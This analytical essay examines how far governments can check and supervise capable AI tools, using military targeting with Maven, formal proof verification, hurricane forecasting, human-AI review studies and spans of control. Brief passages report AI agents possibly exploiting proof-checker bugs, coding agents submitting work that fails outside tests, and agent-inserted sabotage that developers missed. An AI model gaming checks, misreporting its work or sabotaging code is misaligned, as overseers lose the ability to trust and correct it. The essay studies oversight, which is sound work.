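After Minab, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the official intelligence databases.

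Saying that commanders decide doesn't address the critics' complaint, which is about capacity rather than authority. The changes to the software are a better answer, because an automatic comparison with a public map might have revealed the school without taking more of anyone's time. They also show that a disaster that becomes public can push agencies to check more, despite the pressure to check less. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument suggests that analysts will come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is legitimate. That could happen even if the new checks prevent many wrongful strikes, and it would matter most when the software and the database shared the same mistake.

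### Who checks afterwards?

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that no one will check decisions afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine makes them. A military that investigates its strikes can learn which errors its tools make and correct them, even if commanders had little time before the strikes.

The Pentagon has cut the staff for this work. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and that officials say the remaining staff can't investigate major incidents such as Minab. If those nine had to examine all 13,000 targets from the first month of the war, each would have more than 1,400, compared with 325 each for the original 40. In May, The Intercept (2026) reported that a watchdog had found the department might not be complying with its own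 policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

The Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review of the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its internal investigation.

Leaders shrank the center during 2025, before the Iran war began, so these cuts weren't a result of overload, and the responsibility vacuum doesn't explain them. The cuts support a simpler form of the fourth view, in which a government checks less because its leaders don't value the checks.

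Checking afterward is easier in some of Maven's newer uses. According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting. If a wrong recommendation sends spare parts to the wrong base, somebody there will notice and can send them back. In work like this, an agency could reasonably approve most recommendations unread and correct the mistakes as they appear.

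### Why a ruler might welcome it

Checks by officials reduce errors, but they also limit what superiors can do. Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that dictators have always depended on people who might shirk, leak or conspire against them. Capable subordinates are especially dangerous, since a general who wins wars could also lead a coup. So rulers have often chosen loyalty over talent, and governed badly as a result.

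They can get around this problem by using AI to monitor their subordinates, as China's Zero Trust system did, or to replace them. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both statements describe ambitions, not results.

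Nominal approval could give a ruler some of the same freedom even if no officials are replaced, because officials can't refuse an illegal order if they don't notice it is illegal. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 items that reach the invented agency each day are illegal orders, and reviewers refuse every one they properly check. If they check 1,200 items chosen at random, they stop about one illegal order a day. The other 19 go out with an official's signature, which makes them look lawful. This could happen in a democracy too, especially if its leaders decide how many reviewers to employ.

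Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that dictators can escape their dependence on people. During a coup, the engineers who maintain the systems could delay an alert by a few hours or let a data feed fail. A regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep many of them content. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and IT specialists began to leave, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidized their mortgages.

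Gunitsky adds that most autocracies will have to rent advanced AI from abroad. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A government that had replaced half its officials with such a model would have struggled to function during those weeks.

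The doubts about engineers apply only while the systems need engineers. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves. Until then, if officials have stopped reading the outputs, an engineer or a foreign supplier could also tamper with them, and nobody further down the ruler's hierarchy is likely to notice.

### Acting and acting knowingly

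A government may be able to act on many more findings than its officials can understand. When the invented agency approves 20,000 findings a day, it can act on all of them if it has the money and equipment, but its officials still understand the reasons for no more than 1,200. So people who call human review a hard limit and people who expect agencies to stop checking can both be right about the same agency.

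Knowing can also mean knowing how often a system is wrong. Suppose one official is responsible for the whole batch of 20,000 findings, and an audit shows that 2% are wrong. The official knows that about 400 are wrong but not which ones. That isn't enough for air strikes, because commanders have to distinguish civilian from military objects at each target, and a low overall error rate doesn't make a strike on a school lawful.

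A government may also fail to see the combined effect of its separate actions. In one week, the cyber agency might disable a rival's military network, the navy might begin following the rival's submarines, and the treasury might freeze the assets of the rival's largest bank. Each action could be based on a correct finding and have an official's signature. The rival might reasonably conclude that an attack was coming, even though nobody in the government had decided to threaten one.

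## How much human checking does each output need?

The first two views differ on r, the share of outputs that people must review one at a time. Officials can't choose r freely, because it depends on what could show that an output is right. A computer can check some outputs completely. A person can confirm others with a quick test, such as attacking a program to see whether a reported flaw is real. Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, and for advice on whether to back an ally, the best evidence may always be the opinion of people who have thought hard about it.

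The public administration researchers Kim, Kim and Kim use the term "epistemic boundedness" for an agency's inability to verify whether information is true and what it is based on. They argue that generative AI makes this inability a more important constraint than a shortage of information, and they propose formal procedures for verifying AI output. The amount of human work such procedures require varies enormously with the kind of output. The times below are rough estimates.

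| How people can check it | Example | Human time | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| By machine | A proof, or a delivery schedule that must meet fixed conditions | Hours or days to read the conditions, then almost none per output | Whether the conditions are the right ones |
| By a quick test | A flaw in a program | Minutes per output | Anything the test doesn't cover |
| By later results | A storm forecast | Time to keep score | Whether today's forecast is right |
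| Only by judgment | Advice on backing an ally | Hours or weeks per output | Whether other advice would have been better |

### Seventeen million lines and one definition

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading a line a second for six hours a day would need more than three working years to read it. The maintainers of Lean and its library of standard mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

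Computers did nearly all of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists one independent checker that took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads and another that took about 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check Anthropic's proof. But he published the files and instructions for repeating the checks, and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves.

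People still had to make sure the computers had checked the right statement. The formal version of the hypothesis is short: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. This definition was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

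Formal statements are easy to get wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His two lines of code look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because the computer would accept an easy proof of the wrong statement.

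The reading time depends on how long the definitions are, and they can be long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for an important set of exceptional groups. He also found that about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October came with code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a busy official who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

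Checking programs can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried that AI agents would exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, a Lean developer, hadn't seen an agent do this unless asked to. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers written by different people, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Catalini and colleagues' warning about AI checkers with shared blind spots therefore applies much less here.

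A long proof in ordinary prose shows how much time this saves. On the day Alpöge released his code, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that one expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after it was posted, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

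Torres also describes research on a separate danger, that an AI system may translate an incorrect written argument into a correct Lean version. The researchers say the two versions of OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations don't match. A government could make a similar mistake by verifying a formal version of a benefits rule and then publishing a plain-language version with a different meaning.

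Certification doesn't give people an explanation. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a 265-page draft guide to the proof. The guide was written with three AI systems and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians can accept the result now and spend years understanding it, but an agency may have to explain a decision to a judge much sooner.

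Many government outputs must meet conditions that someone can write down, even though few are proofs. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 vaccine delivery schedules a year, and a computer checks that each one gets doses to every clinic before its stock runs out. If officials spend 40 hours agreeing on the conditions, that comes to about 14 seconds of their time per schedule. But if they forget to include the size of the clinics' refrigerators, all 10,000 schedules can pass the check and many will be useless because the doses won't fit.

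### Tests that take minutes

A quick test takes some human time for every output, though far less than a full review. The test has to come from outside the tool, because an AI agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that the work is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in each of its runs, but only 44% of its submissions passed an outside test. An agency that counted submissions would have thought it had more than twice as many working repairs as it did.

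Jarmak recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, so that people spend their time on what programs and tests can't settle. A failed test must also be able to stop the work. In some systems, the software records a reviewer's rejection but doesn't block the change.

A quick check only helps if someone does it. Naito cites evidence that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably made up. Any reviewer could have looked them up, but the papers still passed peer review. The number of outputs people could check quickly is therefore only an upper limit on the number they do check. A conference could have a program look up the references, so that reviewers only had to check the ones it couldn't find.

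### What hurricane forecasters add

Forecasts are harder to check, because officials have to act on them before anyone knows whether they are right. Hurricane forecasts, at least, can be checked within days. The US National Hurricane Center issues its own official forecasts, and researchers score them the same way they score the models' forecasts. Comparing the scores shows what people add to a tool's output.

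The center began using an AI model from Google DeepMind in its official forecasts in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's forecasts can give people an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports scores that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days, and beat them at most time ranges for the second year in a row. The two were about equally accurate on storms' strength. An aid that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

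*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how the center's forecasters blend the best AI and physics-based models and work out what the forecast means for people on the ground. They issue an update every six hours during a hurricane. They also smooth out sudden changes, since a model's predicted path can shift considerably from one run to the next. Michael Brennan, the center's director, considers this continuity one of the main things people contribute.

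Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October, shows both the drawback and the benefit of this approach. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would go toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle. Two days before landfall, the center moved its official forecast track east, but the track was still west of the average of DeepMind's forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted the landfall location most accurately and, three days ahead, predicted the timing to within a few hours. But Meszaros reports that the center's blended forecast was better at predicting the storm's strength.

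So the official path forecasts were less accurate than DeepMind's model would have been alone, and preliminary scores across the season still showed this in mid-October. For strength, relying on forecasters and their blend of models lost little or no accuracy overall. The scores don't show how much of the lost accuracy on paths came from giving weight to worse models and how much came from smoothing.

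Smoothing can improve forecasts when a model is erratic, but the same amount of smoothing can make them worse a few years later, so forecasters have to adjust it as the model improves. Suppose a new run moves the predicted landfall 100 miles east, and the storm will hit either the old location or the new one. If each is equally likely, moving the official forecast 50 miles gives the lowest average squared error. If the new location is right 80% of the time, the best move is 80 miles, and a forecaster who still moves 50 will do worse on average than one who just copies the model.

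The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, which has a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Lowry reports that during Hurricane Lowell in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller path errors than the official forecast but jumped around far more at first. A county that orders an evacuation, cancels it six hours later and then orders it again may do worse than one with a slightly less accurate forecast that changes gradually.

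Forecasters also can't explain why DeepMind's model gets a forecast right, so they rely heavily on its track record. But a model's record on one kind of output doesn't carry over to another. Lowry reports that the European forecasting center's AI model predicted hurricane paths very well in 2025 but was worse at predicting strength than a simple historical average. Anyone who had trusted its strength forecasts because of its record on paths would have badly underestimated some hurricanes. In August 2026, the model's developers introduced a correction that reduced the strength error by a factor of three in tests on past storms.

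Scoring forecasts mostly eases the demand on a government's reviewers, because it takes little time and the center issues an update every six hours however many good models it has. But it works because hurricanes produce many forecasts a season and each gets a clear result within days. A tool that forecasts the effects of a pension reform produces few forecasts, and none gets a clear result that quickly.

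### Advice that nobody can score

Judgments about what would be wise are the hardest outputs to check. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), is one of the few attempts to measure how well AI makes them. It tests models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems at the time, so ability at tasks with checkable answers evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with experts on this task.

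The test is too small to rank the models precisely. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have been close to guessing. It is also unclear what we could conclude from a higher score. If the experts' labels identify the better proposal 80% of the time, a perfect adviser would agree with the labels only 80% of the time. An adviser who was right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of the experts', would agree 77% of the time. On 92 pairs, that is a difference of about three answers, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

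Measuring agreement with experts can therefore identify a poor adviser, but it can hardly show that an adviser is superhuman. A government that buys a "superhuman strategy tool" should ask what the developers compared it with. If they measured its agreement with senior officials, the test could at best show that the tool matches those officials, and the tool would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong.

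The government could instead follow the tool's advice and see what happens, but that takes a long time. Suppose officials make the right choice 60% of the time and the tool 70%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a government would need clear results from about 140 decisions. A cabinet that made ten comparable decisions a year would need 14 years, and by then the tool would be out of date. Real results would also be less clear, because nobody sees what would have happened if the cabinet had chosen differently.

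Officials can reduce the amount of checking by splitting a recommendation into separate claims. Suppose a tool recommends freezing a foreign bank's assets because the bank has financed a weapons program, a freeze would slow the program, the rival government would then negotiate, and this would be worth the harm to allies' trade. An accountant can check the payments. The effect on the program may become visible within months, and the tool may have a track record on similar forecasts. Whether the rival would negotiate is a guess about a single event, and whether the harm to trade is acceptable depends on what the government values. Officials could leave much of the first two claims to tests and track records and spend their time on the last two. This would save many hours of review, but the decision would still depend mostly on the claims that nobody can check.

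### How well people check AI

Even when an agency knows which outputs need human checking, the person checking them may not improve them. The best-known evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI but worsened them when the AI was better.

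Superhuman tools are by definition better than people at their tasks, so the finding is a bad sign for human review. But it is now mostly out of date. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate the best language models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Their average is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular agency's reviewers will do.

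More recent but weaker evidence suggests why people may check poorly. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which 319 office workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That could mean trust makes people careless, or that they sensibly save their effort for tools that need it. Another 2025 study followed 19 experienced doctors in clinics that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. Critics replied that the patients before and after were different and that other measures of skill didn't decline significantly. If the effect is real, reviewers may slowly lose the ability to notice when a tool is wrong.

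Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

When a tool is more accurate, fewer errors can get through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 7% of the errors, 35 remain, but if only 10 are wrong and they miss 30%, 3 remain. The bigger danger with an excellent tool is that reviewers will overrule it when it is right. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch 70 of the errors but also reject 2% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, the agency ends up with 30 missed errors and 198 wrong rejections. That is 228 mistakes, compared with 100 if it had followed the tool without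 review.

With these rates, review reduces the number of mistakes only if the tool is wrong more than about 2.8% of the time. The agency should also consider how serious each mistake is, since stopping 70 wrongful air strikes matters far more than avoiding 198 delays. An agency can also limit the damage by letting reviewers refer doubtful recommendations for a second look but not reject them on their own.

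Keeping reviewers alert may also become more expensive. Bastani and Cachon (2025), in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, model an employer who pays a person to supervise AI, and find that the cost of motivating that person to stay vigilant rises as the AI becomes more reliable. In a simplified version, suppose that checking an output carefully takes effort the reviewer values at $20, and that the employer pays a bonus unless an approved output turns out to be wrong. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus 10% of the time, so the bonus must be at least $200 to make checking worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it must be at least $2,000, and if 0.1% are wrong, at least $20,000. The employer pays the bonus nearly every time, because an approved output is rarely wrong even if the reviewer skipped the check.

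No agency would pay $20,000 to have a parking fine read carefully. That figure applies when only the tool's own mistakes can reveal careless reviewing, and an agency can lower it by deliberately adding errors to the queue. If 5% of the items are known errors and 1% of the rest are wrong, the necessary bonus falls from $2,000 to about $340. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. Adding errors also makes them less rare, which should help reviewers notice them, though fake errors may not resemble real ones. The method works best for outputs with a known right answer, which excludes strategic advice because nobody can plant advice that everyone will later agree was wrong.

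### Where the reviewers' hours go

In the worked examples so far, every finding at the invented agency took half an hour to check. Suppose instead that a computer can check 800 of the 2,000 daily findings, and that reviewers spend 58 hours running a five-minute test on each of another 700. Another 400 come from tools with good track records, and reviewers spend 10 hours a day keeping those records up to date. The last 100 need three hours of judgment each, or 300 hours. The total is 368 of the 600 hours that the reviewers have each day. If the tools doubled their output and the mix stayed the same, the judgments alone would take all 600 hours.

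The second view is therefore strongest for outputs that computers can check. People have to agree on the conditions, but this work grows with the number of different conditions and hardly at all with the number of outputs. Quick tests also support the second view on checking, though they don't shorten the repairs that follow.

For outputs that people can score later, the amount of checking needed depends largely on how soon and how often the results come in. Agencies may be right to approve most of a tool's output unread if it has a long and recent record, and the fourth view predicts they will do so anyway. The hurricane center's forecasters lost accuracy on storm paths by giving the best model too little weight, so human involvement isn't always the cautious choice. If results take decades, or if each case is unlike the last, officials can't learn much from the record and have to rely on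 judgment.

The first view is right about most outputs that depend on judgment alone, because each new piece of advice adds hours of checking that no test can replace. The third view also applies, because checking the tool's facts won't settle a disagreement between officials about what an ally is worth. Nominal approval is also hardest to detect for these outputs. When a forecaster approves a bad storm track, the error becomes clear within the week, but when a minister signs a strategy paper without reading it, others may never have a reason to suspect it.

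## How many tools can one official, or one hierarchy, direct?

Someone has to give an AI tool tasks, answer its questions and notice when it has stalled, as well as check what it returns. The British management writer Lyndall Urwick recommended that a supervisor direct no more than five or six people "whose work interlocks". If that span of control also applied to AI, a government with 40 tools would need seven or eight supervisors, and another level of supervision above them.

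### Counting relationships

In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas made a mathematical argument for narrow spans. He counted every relationship that a supervisor with n subordinates might have to think about. There are n direct relationships, one with each subordinate, and n(n − 1) relationships between subordinates, counting each direction separately. The supervisor may also deal with any subordinate with any group of the others present, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1). The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

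Five subordinates create 100 relationships, ten create 5,210, and 40 create about 22 trillion. By that count, a portfolio of 40 tools would be impossible to supervise.

But this count includes every possible group, whether or not its members affect one another. A supervisor may never need to think about the tax-fraud tool and the road-repair scheduler together. If none of the 40 tools interact, only the 40 direct relationships remain. If the tools fall into eight groups of five and interact only within their groups, there are 800 relationships. Graicunas's formula shows how quickly interaction can complicate a supervisor's job, but it does not measure how much time each relationship takes.

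### Fan-out

Robotics researchers measured the time directly. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat neglect time as a measure of the robot's autonomy. In its simplest form,

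fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can operate ten. The operator spends a minute on each and returns to the first just as it needs help again. Doubling the time each robot can work alone to 18 minutes raises the number to 19, and so does halving the attention it needs to 30 seconds.

This schedule keeps the operator busy every minute and assumes that no two robots need help at once. In practice, robots wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Adding waiting time to interaction time gives a more realistic estimate. With half a minute of waiting, the fan-out falls from ten to seven, and with two minutes it falls to four.

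Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tested how much waiting reduces the number of vehicles one operator can control. One system was highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, which should have kept queues short. Even there, delays from operators losing track of the situation cut capacity by 36% compared with a model that ignored waiting. With that reduction, a predicted capacity of ten vehicles would fall to 6.4.

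The number of robots an operator directs also depends on the operator's trust in them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. If the robot can work alone for 9 minutes but a nervous operator returns to it after 4, the fan-out is five. An operator who wrongly expects it to last 20 minutes could take on 21 robots, but each would spend more than half its time working badly. An official new to a superhuman tool may therefore direct very few of them, however capable they are.

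Leaving supervisors some spare time also helps. In simulations of several operators sharing robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity. One possible reason is that delays grow faster and faster as an operator gets busier. In the simplest model in queueing theory, where requests arrive at random and take a minute each on average, a request waits an average of one minute if the operator is busy half the time, nine minutes at 90%, and 19 minutes at 95%.

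### Developers who run several agents

Programmers who supervise AI agents provide some of the best recent evidence. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. One had sent small, separate tasks to 20. Developers often missed an agent's question and later found the agent stuck. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents wouldn't interfere with each other. One developer found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

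OpenAI's engineers reached a similar limit. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, report that most could comfortably manage three to five sessions with the company's coding agent at once. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what.

A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers found a similar limit for AI tools in general. Fortune (2026) reports that people who used up to three tools said their productivity had risen, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. The survey can't show that the fourth tool caused the drop, since people with too much to do may try more tools. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the workers most at risk of mental fatigue used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents.

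Better software can somewhat raise the number of tools one person can direct. Long and colleagues built a program that plans which tasks can run in parallel, records what each agent has done and flags the ones that need attention. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six coding tasks, with 20 minutes for each set, and used the program for only one set.

| | Without the program | With it |
|---|---|---|
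| Most agents used at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks finished, out of six (average) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |

Tasks finished per minute rose by 63%, but the developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They didn't have to review the code in either condition, so the experiment measured how many agents people could direct but not how many they could check.

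People can probably check the work of far fewer agents than they can run. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. By those figures, a developer who read everything would fall behind a single agent that wrote continuously. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. Developers can run three to five agents partly because they leave much of the work unread.

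This is awkward for anyone legally responsible for an agent's actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of agents' actions strain accountability even when one person oversees one agent, and that the problem becomes acute with many agents. It also notes that an AI monitor can find a problem without preventing it.

OpenAI's engineers got past their own limit when they stopped supervising sessions. They now put tasks on a project board, and a system called Symphony assigns an agent to each task, restarts agents that stall and hands the results to people for review. On some teams, the number of code changes merged into the product rose by 500% within three weeks. The value of the teams' work may have risen less, especially as engineers also began trying more speculative ideas.

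In exchange, the engineers lost the ability to correct an agent halfway through a task, and some results completely missed the point. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that engineers still work directly with agents on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgment. A government could use the same method to draft regulations or write code, because officials can throw away a bad draft. It would be far riskier for negotiations with a foreign company, where the agent might make an offer before any official saw it.

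### Referring only the hard problems

Under Symphony, people see a finished task instead of every step. The economist Luis Garicano modeled a more general version of this arrangement in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers in his model solve the common problems themselves and refer the rest to a more knowledgeable supervisor. The supervisor saves time by dealing only with exceptions, and the workers don't need to learn to solve rare problems.

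Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and refers a share p of these problems to a supervisor, who spends a fraction h of a day on each referral. The supervisor can then support 1/(hp) workers. If a referral takes a tenth of a day, the supervisor can support 100 workers who refer 10% of their problems, or 1,000 workers who refer 1%.

In the hypothetical agency, each tool returns 50 findings a day and a reviewer can check 12. One reviewer can therefore support 2.4 tools if each refers 10% of its findings for review, or 24 tools if each refers 1%.

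The gain may be smaller than tenfold, because the problems that tools still refer are likely to be the hardest. If the remaining 1% take four times as long to resolve, the span rises by only 2.5 times. The span depends on h multiplied by p, so a vendor's advertised referral rate is not enough to calculate it without h.

Garicano's workers also know which problems they can't solve, while an AI tool may not reliably identify its own. Suppose two tools would each get 100 of 1,000 problems wrong if working alone. The first identifies all 100 and refers them, while the second refers only 10 and gives wrong answers to the other 90. The second appears to need a tenth as much supervision, although it is just as fallible and much more dangerous. An agency can tell them apart only by checking some of the answers to problems the tools didn't refer.

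Superhuman tools also reverse the order of knowledge in Garicano's model. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, adds AI to a similar hierarchy. When AI that can work on its own knows about as much as the human workers, it takes over routine problems and people move toward solving exceptions. When it knows as much as the human problem-solvers, it takes over the exceptions and people move toward routine work. Superhuman tools are closer to the second case, so their model would put the tools above most officials.

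Governments put officials in charge anyway, because the public can hold people accountable. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is higher when AI can work on its own than when it can only assist people, so keeping officials in charge lowers output. But their model doesn't account for legitimacy, which a government may reasonably value more than the lost output.

An agency can reduce the demands on its officials' attention by sending different exceptions to different places. An official can choose between a quick vaccine design and a cheap one without knowing any biology. But if a vaccine tool flags an odd laboratory result that may not be real, the official is less able than the tool to judge it, and repeating the experiment would help more.

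### Adding layers

When one supervisor can't handle all the exceptions, an organization can add a layer above. In the invented agency, suppose the tools refer 10% of their 2,000 daily findings to officials, who spend half an hour on each. The 200 referrals take 100 hours a day, which is work for about 17 people. If those officials settle 90% and pass on the other 20, which take two hours each, the next layer needs seven people. If that layer also settles 90%, two a day reach the cabinet, or 500 a year, which is twice as many as the cabinet in the earlier example could decide.

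The extra layers help only because they settle problems. If each layer passed on half of what it received, 50 problems a day would reach the cabinet, and the overload Galbraith described would move to the top.

Layers also distort orders on the way down. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that each layer carries out only part of what its superiors intend, and that these losses multiply across layers and can limit how large a firm should grow. If each supervisor directs 10 people or tools, a government needs three layers of supervisors to direct 1,000 tools. If each step loses 10% of the original intent, 73% (0.9³) reaches the tools. If each supervisor directs 32, the government needs only two layers, and 81% (0.9²) reaches them.

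The wider span has this advantage only if supervisors do their jobs equally well with 32 subordinates. If they have less time to explain each order and the loss rises to about 15% per layer, two layers preserve no more than three layers did at 10%. If AI agents cut the loss to 1% per layer, in line with Ball's prediction of nearly lossless command, three layers would preserve 97% and two would preserve 98%, so a government would have little reason to remove layers to reduce the loss.

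Information also takes time to travel up the hierarchy. The economist Roy Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) analyzes this delay using the example of adding up a list of numbers. A processor, which could be a person or a machine, takes one step to add one number to its total. One processor needs 1,000 steps to add 1,000 numbers. Five hundred processors can each add two numbers and then combine their totals in pairs, which takes 11 steps. More processors can't make it faster, because the totals still have to be combined. A million numbers take at least 21 steps, so with enough processors, a task a thousand times larger takes only ten more steps.

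This works for adding numbers or finding the most urgent item in a list, because partial results are easy to combine, but it works less well for choosing a package of measures that affect one another.

Radner's result also shows why a flat hierarchy can be slow. Suppose 1,000 tools each send a report, and every supervisor spends half an hour on each report received before sending a single report upward. Orders lose 10% of their intent at each layer on the way down.

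| Span | Layers of supervisors | Supervisors | Intent that reaches the tools | Working hours until the top has the full picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 1,000 | 35% | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 73% | 15 |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 81% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 500 |

When supervisors read every report, a wider span needs fewer people and loses less of an order as it is passed down, but reports take longer to reach the top because each supervisor has more to read. If only one report in 16 were an exception that needed reading, a supervisor with a span of 32 would read two, and the full picture would reach the top in 2 hours instead of 32. By reducing exceptions, the government could therefore keep the small staff of a wide span and still get reports to the top as fast as a narrow span does.

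### Meta's fifty engineers per manager

Companies have been widening managers' spans of control, though mostly over people rather than AI tools. The average number of people reporting to a US manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, according to Gallup figures in *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026). In March 2026, Meta had plans for a new applied AI division with 50 employees per manager, twice the 25 that people usually regard as the outer limit.

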